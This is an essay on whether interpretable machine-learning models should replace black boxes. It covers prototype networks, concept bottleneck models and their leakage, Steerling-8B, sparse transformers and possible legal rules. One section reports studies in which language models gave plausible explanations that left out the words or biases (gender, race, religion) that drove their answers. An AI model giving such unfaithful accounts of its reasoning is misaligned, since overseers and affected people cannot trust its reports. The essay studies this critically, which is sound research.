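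Liu and Yang also measured how often explanations lead to real discoveries. Their auditor flagged 601 relationships in the clean models as unexpected. Only 11 percent of these held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A conventional statistical scan of the data produced a shorter list, of which 28 percent held up. When Liu and Yang kept only relationships that also passed a check on the original data, the rates were about equal, at 33 percent for the auditor and 30 percent for the scan. Nineteen distinct relationships from the auditor passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of them.

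Deriving hypotheses from a model may therefore add little to ordinary statistics when the data come in meaningful columns, though this evidence is from one much-studied dataset. Scanning columns can't find patterns in stained tissue, so the diabetes study may be closer to the kind of problem where explanations are useful.

### Is "interpretable" any better proven?

Critics can also ask Rudin for proof that people understand the models she recommends. Lipton's point that a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a small network applies to any model called interpretable because of its type. Páez adds that none of the methods in a large survey of explanation techniques came with a real experiment on how long people take to understand the explanatory model. Those explanatory models are often trees and rules, the same forms Rudin recommends.

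The rules a model applied to a case can be a true account of what it computed but a poor guide to what would change the result. Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have shown that the path a case follows through a decision tree can include many tests that the result doesn't depend on. The Broward County rule list has a similar weakness, even though it is short. Its first rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences could reasonably conclude from this rule that his prediction will change once he turns 21. It won't, because the list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, whatever their age.

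Rudin has a good answer to the point about size. Under her definition, a decision tree with thousands of branches isn't interpretable just because it is a tree. But developers then have to show that the people reading each model can understand it, and few test this.

Her position on redundancy is stronger. The man can read the other two rules and discover the problem himself. For a larger tree, a program can quickly find a set of facts that guarantees the verdict, none of which can be dropped. This is usually infeasible for complex models. Oh cites proofs that finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is typically NP-hard or worse, so no known method keeps computing time manageable in the worst case. A post-hoc explanation can therefore help even with a simple model, and it is most likely to be exact there.

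### What the two sides still dispute

When an interpretable model predicts loan defaults as well as any other model, Fleisher would favour it, and London's argument gives no reason to reject it. The main disagreement is about cases such as a network that reads scans more accurately than any interpretable model tried so far.

Rudin and defenders of black boxes disagree about what a hospital must do to justify using a black-box network. Rudin wants the hospital to make a serious attempt at an interpretable model before it accepts the network. Defenders of black boxes want it to show that the network works on new patients and to keep monitoring it, but they don't require it to look for an alternative first. A failed search doesn't prove that no interpretable model exists, so the two demands can lead to different decisions even when everyone agrees on the test results.

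The other dispute is over what the hospital owes the patient. If it owes her only the best available prediction, an approximate explanation is a bonus, and its errors are tolerable as long as it helps her doctors more often than it misleads them. But an approximation isn't enough, however useful, if she is owed the actual reason for the decision. Most people would probably want both, and would accept a slightly worse prediction, but not a much worse one, in return for a reason they could check. Neither Rudin nor her critics say how many correct diagnoses they would give up for a readable reason.

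## What part did the argument play in concept bottleneck models?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts named human concepts, such as bone spurs on an X-ray, and then uses them to predict the outcome. This is close to what Rudin asks of image models, but the citations show little direct influence from her essay. The idea came mainly from older work in computer vision, and her own group developed a different kind of interpretable network.

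Images are the hardest case for Rudin's argument. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, where sparsity doesn't help. She suggests starting from how experts explain images to each other, usually by pointing to parts of the picture and saying why those parts matter. If a network classified an image by comparing parts in this way, the comparison would be how it actually made the prediction, not an explanation added later.

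### Comparing parts of a bird with earlier birds

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network of this kind called ProtoPNet, and Rudin was one of the authors. It identifies 200 species of bird from photographs in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers, the usual first stage of an image network, turn the photograph into a grid of 49 patches. A list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describes each patch.
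2. The network holds ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in total. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of one training photograph, such as the head of a particular red-bellied woodpecker.
3. For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d² to every patch and converts it into a similarity score, log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)], where ε is a very small constant. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
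4. For each species, the network multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the best match to a head prototype scored 6.499 and the best match to a wing prototype scored 4.392. With weights of 1, their initial value in training, these two matches add 10.891 points to that species' total.

Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, so that patches are close to prototypes of their own species and far from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photograph of that species, so that people can see what the prototype represents. Finally, it adjusts the weights, pushing those between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero so that the network relies less on what a bird doesn't look like.

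The table compares ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped photographs with that of the ordinary networks it was built on.

| Base network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

Prototypes improved the accuracy of the two weakest networks but lowered that of the other four by up to 3.5 points, which is more than most of the gaps on structured data about people. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, but combining three ordinary networks would probably help too. The combined ProtoPNet model also has 30 prototypes per species for a reader to check.

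*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of real images. The third reason is the weakest, because the network measures similarity between lists of numbers that nobody can read, so two patches can score as similar even when they look different to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that carefully designed noise, or just JPEG compression artefacts, could distort the comparison.

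Even when a match looks right, a reader can't tell whether it depends on the colour of the head or its shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a separate method that explains the prototypes after training, which adds post-hoc explanations to a model designed to make them unnecessary.

Rudin's group also developed concept whitening, a method that reorganises a single layer of a network (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020, *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*). It removes correlations between the layer's numbers and rotates its axes so that images of a chosen concept, such as "airplane", score high on one axis. Accuracy at recognising scenes stayed within one percentage point of the original networks'. In an early layer, the images that scored highest for "airplane" mostly showed white or grey objects on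 a blue background, which suggests that the network used these features at that stage. But the prediction doesn't have to pass through the named concepts, and the researchers say the method doesn't provide a full understanding of the network's computations.

### Predicting the concepts first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) based the whole prediction on the concepts. Their model has the form f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into a list of concept values and f turns that list into a prediction. Training requires images that people have labelled with both the outcome and the concepts.

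They tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the knees, the model predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten features that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint. For the birds, it predicted the species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is black. There are three ways to train such a model:

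- **Independent.** The algorithm trains g to predict the concepts from images, and trains f separately to predict the outcome from the true concepts.
- **Sequential.** It trains g in the same way, then trains f on the concept values that g predicts.
- **Joint.** It trains both at once by minimising Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

In the joint formula, L_Y measures the error in predicting outcome yᵢ for image i, and L_C measures the error in predicting its j-th concept, cᵢⱼ. λ sets the weight given to the concept error. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning, and as λ grows very large, joint training becomes sequential training.

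| Model | Typical error, knees (grades) | Wrong species, birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee images, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the training images to match the ordinary network. On the bird images, the bottleneck raised the error rate by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Knee grading suits the method unusually well because radiologists assign the grade using the same features as the bottleneck, whereas many diagnoses have no agreed checklist.

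Koh and colleagues also tried the post-hoc alternative of training an ordinary network and then looking for the concepts inside it with a simple linear classifier. This got about 9 percent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3 percent for the bottleneck models. For cases where people know in advance which concepts they want, the result supports Rudin's advice to build them in.

The concepts can also make a model less reliant on shortcuts. In another test, the researchers gave each species its own type of background during training, such as a forest path, and shuffled the backgrounds afterwards. The ordinary network then misidentified 63 percent of the birds, compared with 48 percent for the joint bottleneck. Several species share each attribute, so a background is a less reliable clue to an attribute than to a species. The bottleneck still made more than twice as many errors as it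 did on normal photographs.

These models are only partly readable. In the knee model, f is a small neural network with three layers, so a doctor can see the ten concept values but can't easily follow how they produce the grade. In the bird model, f is a weighted sum, but 112 attributes and 200 species require 22,400 weights. In both models, g, which computes the concept values from the image, is a large neural network.

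### Correcting a concept

A doctor who disagrees with a concept value can change it and let f recalculate the prediction. Suppose an invented model uses just two concepts, each graded from 0 to 3:

grade = 0.2 + 0.8 × joint narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs

The network assigns an X-ray a value of 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, so it predicts a grade of 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.0. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is only a flaw in the image. She changes the bone spur value to 0, and the prediction falls to 1.0. A doctor can correct the seizure score in the same way.

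Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The bird models also improved, but large gains required correcting several groups of attributes. The independent models gained the most, because their f had learned from true concept values.

No doctors took part, so these gains depend on somebody noticing each mistake and always knowing the right value. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's workings were no better at correcting its errors. Corrections also fail if a number labelled "bone spurs" measures something else as well. When the researchers reduced λ from 1 to 0.01 in a jointly trained knee model, replacing its concept values with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse.

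### Where the idea came from

Koh and colleagues present their model as a return to an old idea. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues recognised faces through named attributes, and Lampert and colleagues did the same for animals. Neural networks trained directly on the final task soon predicted better, and researchers largely stopped using bottlenecks until around 2018, when they revived them for specific tasks such as diagnosing eye disease. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) cites another forerunner from 2018, a method by Zhou and colleagues that learned a layer of labelled concepts, though they did not call it a bottleneck.

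*Concept Bottleneck Models* cites neither Rudin's essay nor ProtoPNet. It does cite the concept whitening paper, which cites the essay for the distinction between inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. That link is indirect at most, because Koh and colleagues cite concept whitening as an example of learning concepts from separate datasets. Their introduction starts from a different need, that of a radiologist who wants to question and correct a model.

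They also compare their model with a self-explaining neural network from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, which appeared in June 2018, before Rudin's essay. It contained two ideas that people might otherwise trace to her. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that explanations after the fact may be the only option for existing models, but that new models should ideally explain themselves by design. They also proposed explaining images through higher-level concepts instead of pixels. Their model has the form f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), where each hᵢ measures how strongly a concept is present and each θᵢ is a weight that changes only gradually between similar cases. The network in their experiments learned concepts without names, and people had to work out what the concepts meant from example images.

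Rudin used ProtoPNet as evidence that interpretable image models were possible, but even this network doesn't derive from the essay. Its first version dates from June 2018, and a later version cites work from 2019 but not the essay.

Been Kim worked in both lines of research. She wrote a 2014 paper on prototypes with Rudin and later co-wrote *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Researchers working on similar networks also knew the essay early, since *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* cited it in May 2019. The missing citation doesn't prove that Koh and colleagues were unaware of the argument. But the documented sources of their model are attribute-based vision and earlier concept networks, and people were already arguing for built-in interpretability when Rudin wrote the best-known version of the argument.

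### When a concept value carries extra information

Leakage is information that passes through a concept's value without being part of the concept's meaning. Koh and colleagues left cysts out of their ten concepts because cysts were too rare. If cysts help to predict the grade, joint training could make the invented knee model add 1 to its value for bone spurs whenever it detects a cyst. A radiologist who looks at a knee with cysts and no spurs would correctly change the spur value from 1 to 0, and the predicted grade would fall by 0.5. Her correction would make the prediction worse because it would also remove the information about the cysts.

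In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested for leakage by allowing knee models only one concept at a time. The true value of the tenth concept predicts the grade with a typical error of 0.80. A joint model restricted to that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it had with all ten concepts. The model's value for that concept must therefore have carried much other information about the knee. The independent and sequential models had errors of 0.79 and 0.75, much closer to the error from the true concept.

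Sequential training doesn't always prevent leakage, though. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so neither concept was ever present. The model should have been correct half the time, but it was correct 69 percent of the time. The network output a probability for each concept rather than a plain no, and the second map learned to use the way these probabilities varied with the shape of the digit.

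Leaving out a relevant concept makes leakage worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had only two of the concepts. The true values of those two allow an AUC of 0.875, and the joint model reached 0.999 by passing information about the third concept through them. Anyone reading the model's concept values would have thought that two concepts were enough. Concept whitening didn't stop leakage either, because removing correlations doesn't remove every relationship. A number and its square, for example, can be uncorrelated even though the first determines the second.

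The simplest remedy is to turn each concept value into a yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports tests on data whose concepts carry no information about the outcome. Models using probabilities still predicted the outcome well, but with yes-or-no values their accuracy fell to about 50 percent, as it should with uninformative concepts.

Researchers disagree about whether this fully prevents leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that such models can't leak by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about digit images than expected, and they suspect that leakage may always be a risk. The answer probably depends partly on how f is trained. The network's mistakes about the concepts can also form a pattern, but f can learn to use it only if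 it trains on the predicted values, which independent training avoids. Independent training also produced one of the least accurate bird models, so some of the joint model's better score may have come from leakage.

### Does the wing concept come from the wing?

A model can predict a concept correctly from the wrong part of the image. When Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for bird concepts, the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and several saliency methods failed to mark the leg for "leg color". This happened with independent models as well as joint ones, so leakage from joint training can't be the only cause.

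The researchers warn that saliency methods may not suit these models. The training labels are another possible explanation. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, based on a majority vote. A network could therefore learn to recognise the species from the whole bird and report the leg colour that goes with it. It would usually be right, but it could get the colour wrong for a bird with unusual legs, and the colour it reported would add little evidence about the species.

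### Remedies and their tests

Researchers can now measure leakage directly. One measure compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the outcome with how much its true value reveals. Another compares how much the predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both to four designs, with one training run each. On the first measure, the standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and two newer designs scored about 0.10. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

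*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single layer of concepts with a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. In a standard bottleneck, meaningless random concepts can preserve the information the model needs if there are enough of them, and the number required is roughly proportional to the size of the preceding layer. A tree with ten decision points needs about ten times as many in total, because each point needs that number. This makes it harder for a model with a limited number of concepts to predict well by leakage, but it doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

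In November 2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reported a design that showed no sign of leakage in two tests. One test scrambles the concepts and checks whether accuracy falls to chance, which is 10 percent on a set of pictures with ten categories. The label-free bottleneck, which doesn't need people to label images with concepts, leaked strongly. The new design's developers ran the tests themselves, and passing both doesn't rule out other forms of leakage.

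### Bottlenecks added after training

Few datasets come with concept labels, so researchers also add bottlenecks to existing networks. According to *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022), Losch and colleagues did this in 2019, a year before Koh and colleagues' paper. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou turned it into a general method in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images, with the concept present in one image of each pair. A linear classifier finds the direction in the trained network's activations that best separates the two groups. A new image's position along that direction is its value for the concept, and the prediction is a sparse weighted sum of these values.

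If the concepts aren't sufficient, a hybrid version corrects the concept-based prediction by adding a second one made directly from the network's internal numbers. The table shows accuracy for the first three tasks and AUC for the two skin tasks.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| A hundred kinds of object | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
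| Bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin cancer, first dataset | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin cancer, second dataset | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that eight concepts were enough to match the original network on both skin datasets, which is roughly true of the first, but on the second the AUC fell by 0.085. The hybrid recovers most of the loss by letting information bypass the concepts. The researchers found that the bypass mostly corrected wrong predictions and left confident ones alone, but they concede that it may dominate when the concepts are inadequate. A patient whose diagnosis came from the bypass would learn little from the list of concepts.

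Good accuracy also doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. Suppose the trained network's last layer holds two numbers, 3 and 2. Someone calls their sum "stripes" and their difference "wings", which gives concept values of 5 and 1. Both names are meaningless, but the map from concepts to predictions can still recover the original numbers, since half of 5 + 1 is 3 and half of 5 − 1 is 2, and then predict exactly as the original network did. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this, assuming that the network's internal numbers vary in only a limited number of directions, and confirmed in experiments that random concepts can reach competitive accuracy.

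They identify two reasons why a model can still misidentify properly chosen concepts. A direction learned from one collection of images, such as striped fabrics, may not detect stripes on birds. And when another AI model labels the concepts, it may make systematic mistakes, such as always labelling sky and clouds together. Random labelling mistakes do less harm because they can cancel out. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measures that check the concepts separately from final accuracy, and found that these detected failures that accuracy had missed.

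Post-hoc bottlenecks don't fit neatly on either side of Rudin's contrast. A separate method adds the concepts after training, as with a post-hoc explanation. But in the version without a bypass, the weighted sum of concepts makes the prediction, so there is no separate model to explain inaccurately. Timing never cleanly separated the two sides, since some interpretable models also build on trained networks. ProtoPNet starts from a network already trained to recognise other images, and Chen, Bei and Rudin add concept whitening to trained networks with one more pass through the training data.

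The prediction has to pass through the concepts, and each concept's value has to measure what its name describes. These two conditions matter more than when the concepts are added to the network. Hybrids only partly meet the first condition, and leakage violates the second even in networks that had the concepts from the start. The inputs to a point score based on age and prior arrests have clear meanings, but every concept network needs separate evidence that its concepts match their names. This includes newer networks such as the language model built around a concept bottleneck in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Rudin's claim that an interpretable model provides its own faithful explanation therefore holds for the final sum over the concepts, but not automatically for the network that computes the concepts from the image.

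## Can a language model be interpretable by construction?

Language models are the hardest case for Rudin's argument, because neither their inputs nor their outputs have a fixed form. A language model receives tokens rather than meaningful columns, and a token is a string of characters that may mean nothing by itself. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts the list to fit the surrounding text, so "bat" may lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. Billions of automatically tuned parameters control these adjustments. A rule list about tokens would be little more useful than one about pixels. The output is also open-ended. A point score gives one risk, but a language model may answer a question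 about a borrower with several paragraphs, and it makes a separate prediction for every token in them.

Organisations have begun to use language models in consequential work, such as screening job applications. A bank with tabular data doesn't need a language model to predict defaults, since an interpretable additive model does so almost as well as the best black box. Decisions that depend on text, such as a doctor's notes or a reference letter, are the difficult cases.

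### A model's account of its own reasoning

When a user asks an ordinary language model for its reasons, the answer is usually fluent and plausible, but it may not give the factors that produced the decision. Rudin raised the same objection to post-hoc explanations.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested whether the explanations of 75 language models were faithful by inserting a single word into a question and running the model again. If the answer changes, the word mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In one question, Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a man was outdoors, given that he was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. It assigned 99.8 percent probability to the answer that the text doesn't settle the matter. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8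 percent to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation didn't mention the word "greyish". It was that he was sweeping the ground, which was also in the original text.

A model could pass this test by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often explanations mention inserted words that didn't change the answer. On their main measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the mentions carry no information about which words changed the answer. A model that mentions 60 percent of the words that changed its answer and 20 percent of those that didn't scores 0.7.

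Larger and more capable models did better on every measure, which is encouraging for self-explanation. But an explanation that mentions the inserted word doesn't show that the model used it in the way described, and an auditor has to think of the right word to insert. Siegel and colleagues also cite a study of eight leading models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. It found that the models' explanations left out biases involving gender, race, religion and the formality of an applicant's writing.

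### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable language models, tries to build the explanation into the model. In February 2026 it released an eight-billion-parameter model, which it announced in *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026). In June, Madsen and colleagues published a technical report on the model, and Plant and Guo invited partners to try a platform that runs on it (*Introducing Clarity*, 2026). The company produced all the results on Steerling described here.

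The model needs a list of concepts, and Madsen and colleagues found no existing list that was broad enough. They made one in four steps:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and another language model, Mistral Small, tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and tone.
2. An algorithm sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" would belong together, for example. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters.
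3. Mistral Small named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 entries, including about 125 for tone, demographic groups and safety-related subjects.
4. A smaller model learned to apply these labels and marked the concepts in 11 billion passages of training text.

An ordinary language model ends with a list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. It multiplies h by a list of weights, W_y, to get a score for each token y that could go there. Steerling first divides h into three parts:

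h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of lists of numbers that stand for the named concepts. The second part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 further concepts that emerge in training and have no names beforehand, and ε is whatever remains. The score therefore divides in the same way:

score of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

The first term divides again into one contribution per named concept. In an example with invented numbers, the model is about to write "refuse" in a report on a borrower.

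| Source | Contribution to the score of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| Late payments (named) | +1.6 |
| Household debt (named) | +0.8 |
| Other named concepts | −0.2 |
| Unnamed concepts | +1.5 |
| Remainder | +0.4 |
| Total | 4.1 |

If the bank's staff delete "late payments" at this point and leave the rest alone, the score falls by exactly 1.6.

The three parts always add up to h because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts fail to reproduce. Anyone could divide an ordinary model's h in the same way using meaningless concepts, so the exact sum doesn't show that Steerling's concepts are meaningful. Their meaning has to come from training, which penalises Steerling when its concept values disagree with the labels, when the unnamed concepts fail to reproduce what the named ones miss, and when the two groups overlap. Training also deletes the remainder at random so that the model relies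 on it less.

### What the concept layer costs

To find out whether the concept layer makes a model worse, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it, at sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They tested both the usual kind of language model, which predicts the next token, and Steerling's kind, which fills in blanks. In both, the layer slightly changed the rate at which error falls as computation grows. They concluded that the layer makes a model only slightly worse and that this effect doesn't increase with scale. That is plausible because the concept list stays the same length as models grow, so the layer's share of the parameters falls from about 89 percent in the smallest model to 4 percent in Steerling.

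There is less evidence for large models. The computing budgets for the small concept models span a 31-fold range, and Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of them. The fitted curve predicted Steerling's error fairly well (2.61, against an actual 2.72). But the experiment didn't include a matching eight-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, so any estimate of the layer's loss in performance at that size is an extrapolation.

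Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with other open models of similar size, whose makers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and on a partly different set of six tests for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
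| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The company's claim to be within about 10 percent of these models holds for the base versions, whose average is 57.8. For the instruction-following versions, which people would normally use, the average is 45.4 and Steerling is 26 percent below it. The concept layer may not be the cause of this gap. Steerling had less computation, and its main training text contained little mathematics or code. Madsen and colleagues also found that they had hidden too many tokens late in training, which damaged the model's general knowledge. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but not how much the layer reduces performance. All the models Steerling was compared with are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

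### How much passes through named concepts

In the finished model, concepts account for 89 percent of the contributions to a score, measured in absolute value, and the remainder accounts for 11 percent. The 89 percent includes both named and unnamed concepts. In the invented example, the concepts' share would be 3.7 out of 4.1, or 90 percent, and it would still be 90 percent if the named concepts contributed only 0.2 and the unnamed ones 3.5. To understand the decision, a person needs to know the share from named concepts alone, which this measure doesn't show.

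Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the trained model changes its scores on several tests only slightly. But Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because small models trained without one from the start levelled off at about 31 percent accuracy in choosing how a passage continues, compared with 36 percent for models that had one and 25 percent for guessing.

The named and unnamed concepts also overlap. Madsen and colleagues' measure of overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during the last stage of training, when the model learned to follow instructions. If an unnamed concept carries some of the information about late payments, deleting the named concept removes only part of that information, and the 1.6 in the table understates how much late payments mattered.

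A critic in an online forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, warned that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. Experiments that boosted a chosen concept partly address this concern. A language model rated how strongly the concept appeared in Steerling's text, from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.03 without intervention and 1.25 with the boost, after the team had trained Steerling to respond to it. Asking an earlier version for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91, with better writing.

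The named concepts therefore affect the text, but they may still be a poor guide to why the model reached a decision. Suppose its earlier layers determine that it will refuse the loan because of the borrower's religion. Refusals and late payments often occur together in the training text, so the coming refusal could raise the value for "late payments". The bank would then see the same table as if late payments had caused the refusal.

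### Do people agree on what the concepts mean?

Madsen and colleagues showed nine people lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept. The participants named each concept and rated how recognisable it was, without seeing its official name. They rated the concept recognisable in 55 percent of responses, borderline in 27 percent and incoherent in 17 percent. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, which means that differences between concepts accounted for 43 percent of the variation in ratings and disagreement about the same concept accounted for the rest.

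Eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 for the name of a similar concept.

This study tested the names against training text, not against what Steerling's numbers represent. To check the numbers, the team took the tokens whose scores each concept raises most and had a language model, Mistral Small, rate how well they fit the concept's name. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5. This is weaker evidence than the human ratings because Mistral Small had also named the concepts.

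### Would Rudin call it interpretable?

By Rudin's standard, Steerling has the same gap as other concept networks, because people can follow only the last step, a sum. The concept values come from 32 layers of an ordinary opaque network, so they are as opaque to readers as the external risk estimate was to the loan applicant. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, such as how much each concept added to a score.

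The sum is also far too long for anyone to keep in mind at once, since each token's score can draw on 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. Most of the named concepts are topics, and a report that refuses a loan because of late payments has much the same topics as one that approves it despite them. The reports differ in how the model weighed the facts, which happens in the layers nobody can read.

Steerling offers two other kinds of explanation, and neither avoids the problems of post-hoc methods. It scores the words in a prompt with Integrated Gradients, one of the methods covered by Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, though it has a better reference point than most models because its training includes hidden tokens and therefore covers inputs with missing words. It can also retrieve related training passages. The February announcement described these as the data that "drove the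 output", but the technical report claims only that they are similar to the output.

Still, unlike an ordinary language model, Steerling lets its users look up a concept in a fixed list, remove it and know the immediate effect on a score. This could help a developer find out why a model keeps bringing up an unwanted subject, but it doesn't explain why a borrower was refused a loan.

### Removing most of the connections

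OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers apply a constraint throughout the network, which is closer to what Rudin means by sparsity. Training forces most weights to zero, so each part of the network connects to only a few others. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance. For each simple task, researchers delete every part of the model that the task doesn't need and study the remaining circuit.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that circuits in sparse models are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Removing only a circuit's few components severely damaged performance on the task. This result shows that the circuit is part of the computation that produces the answer, so it is better evidence of faithfulness than a convincing description would be.

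*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, where the same weight may do different jobs in different circuits. But these networks keep only some of a language model's ability, and the circuits perform simple tasks. Following everything a model does when it reads a medical file and recommends a treatment would also require understanding far more than a few circuits.

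The OpenAI researchers also train sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. This might let people study a capable model through a sparse model that is easier to read. The sparse model would be a post-hoc explanation of the capable one, so someone would have to check that the two compute their answers in the same way.

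## Does the law require an interpretable model?

As of December 2026, neither EU law nor the American federal rules on credit require an interpretable model for high-stakes decisions. Both give people a right to reasons in some cases, but a company can often provide these with an accurate post-hoc explanation. In 2019 Rudin proposed that lawmakers go further.

### Two proposals for a rule on models

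The stronger proposal would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin suggests that selling a black box in that situation could count as a form of false advertising. She thinks the rule could at least stop companies from selling recidivism models, and possibly credit scores.

Under the weaker proposal, an organisation that introduces a black box would have to try interpretable methods on the same task and report how accurate they are. It could keep the black box, but others could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth having.

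Rudin makes the organisation responsible for searching for an interpretable model but doesn't specify how thorough the search must be. Since no search can cover every kind of interpretable model, a regulator could name the kinds to try, such as decision trees with up to ten leaves and point scores with up to ten items. The organisation would then know when it had done enough, although it might keep a black box that another kind of interpretable model could have matched.

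A company that profits from its black box also has a reason to search badly for an interpretable model, for example by comparing a carefully tuned ensemble with a decision tree from CART. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics need data to run their own search. Because the Florida records were public, researchers could show that three rules match the accuracy of COMPAS. A bank can't publish its customers' files, so a regulator might have to hold the data and run outsiders' model-training code on it.

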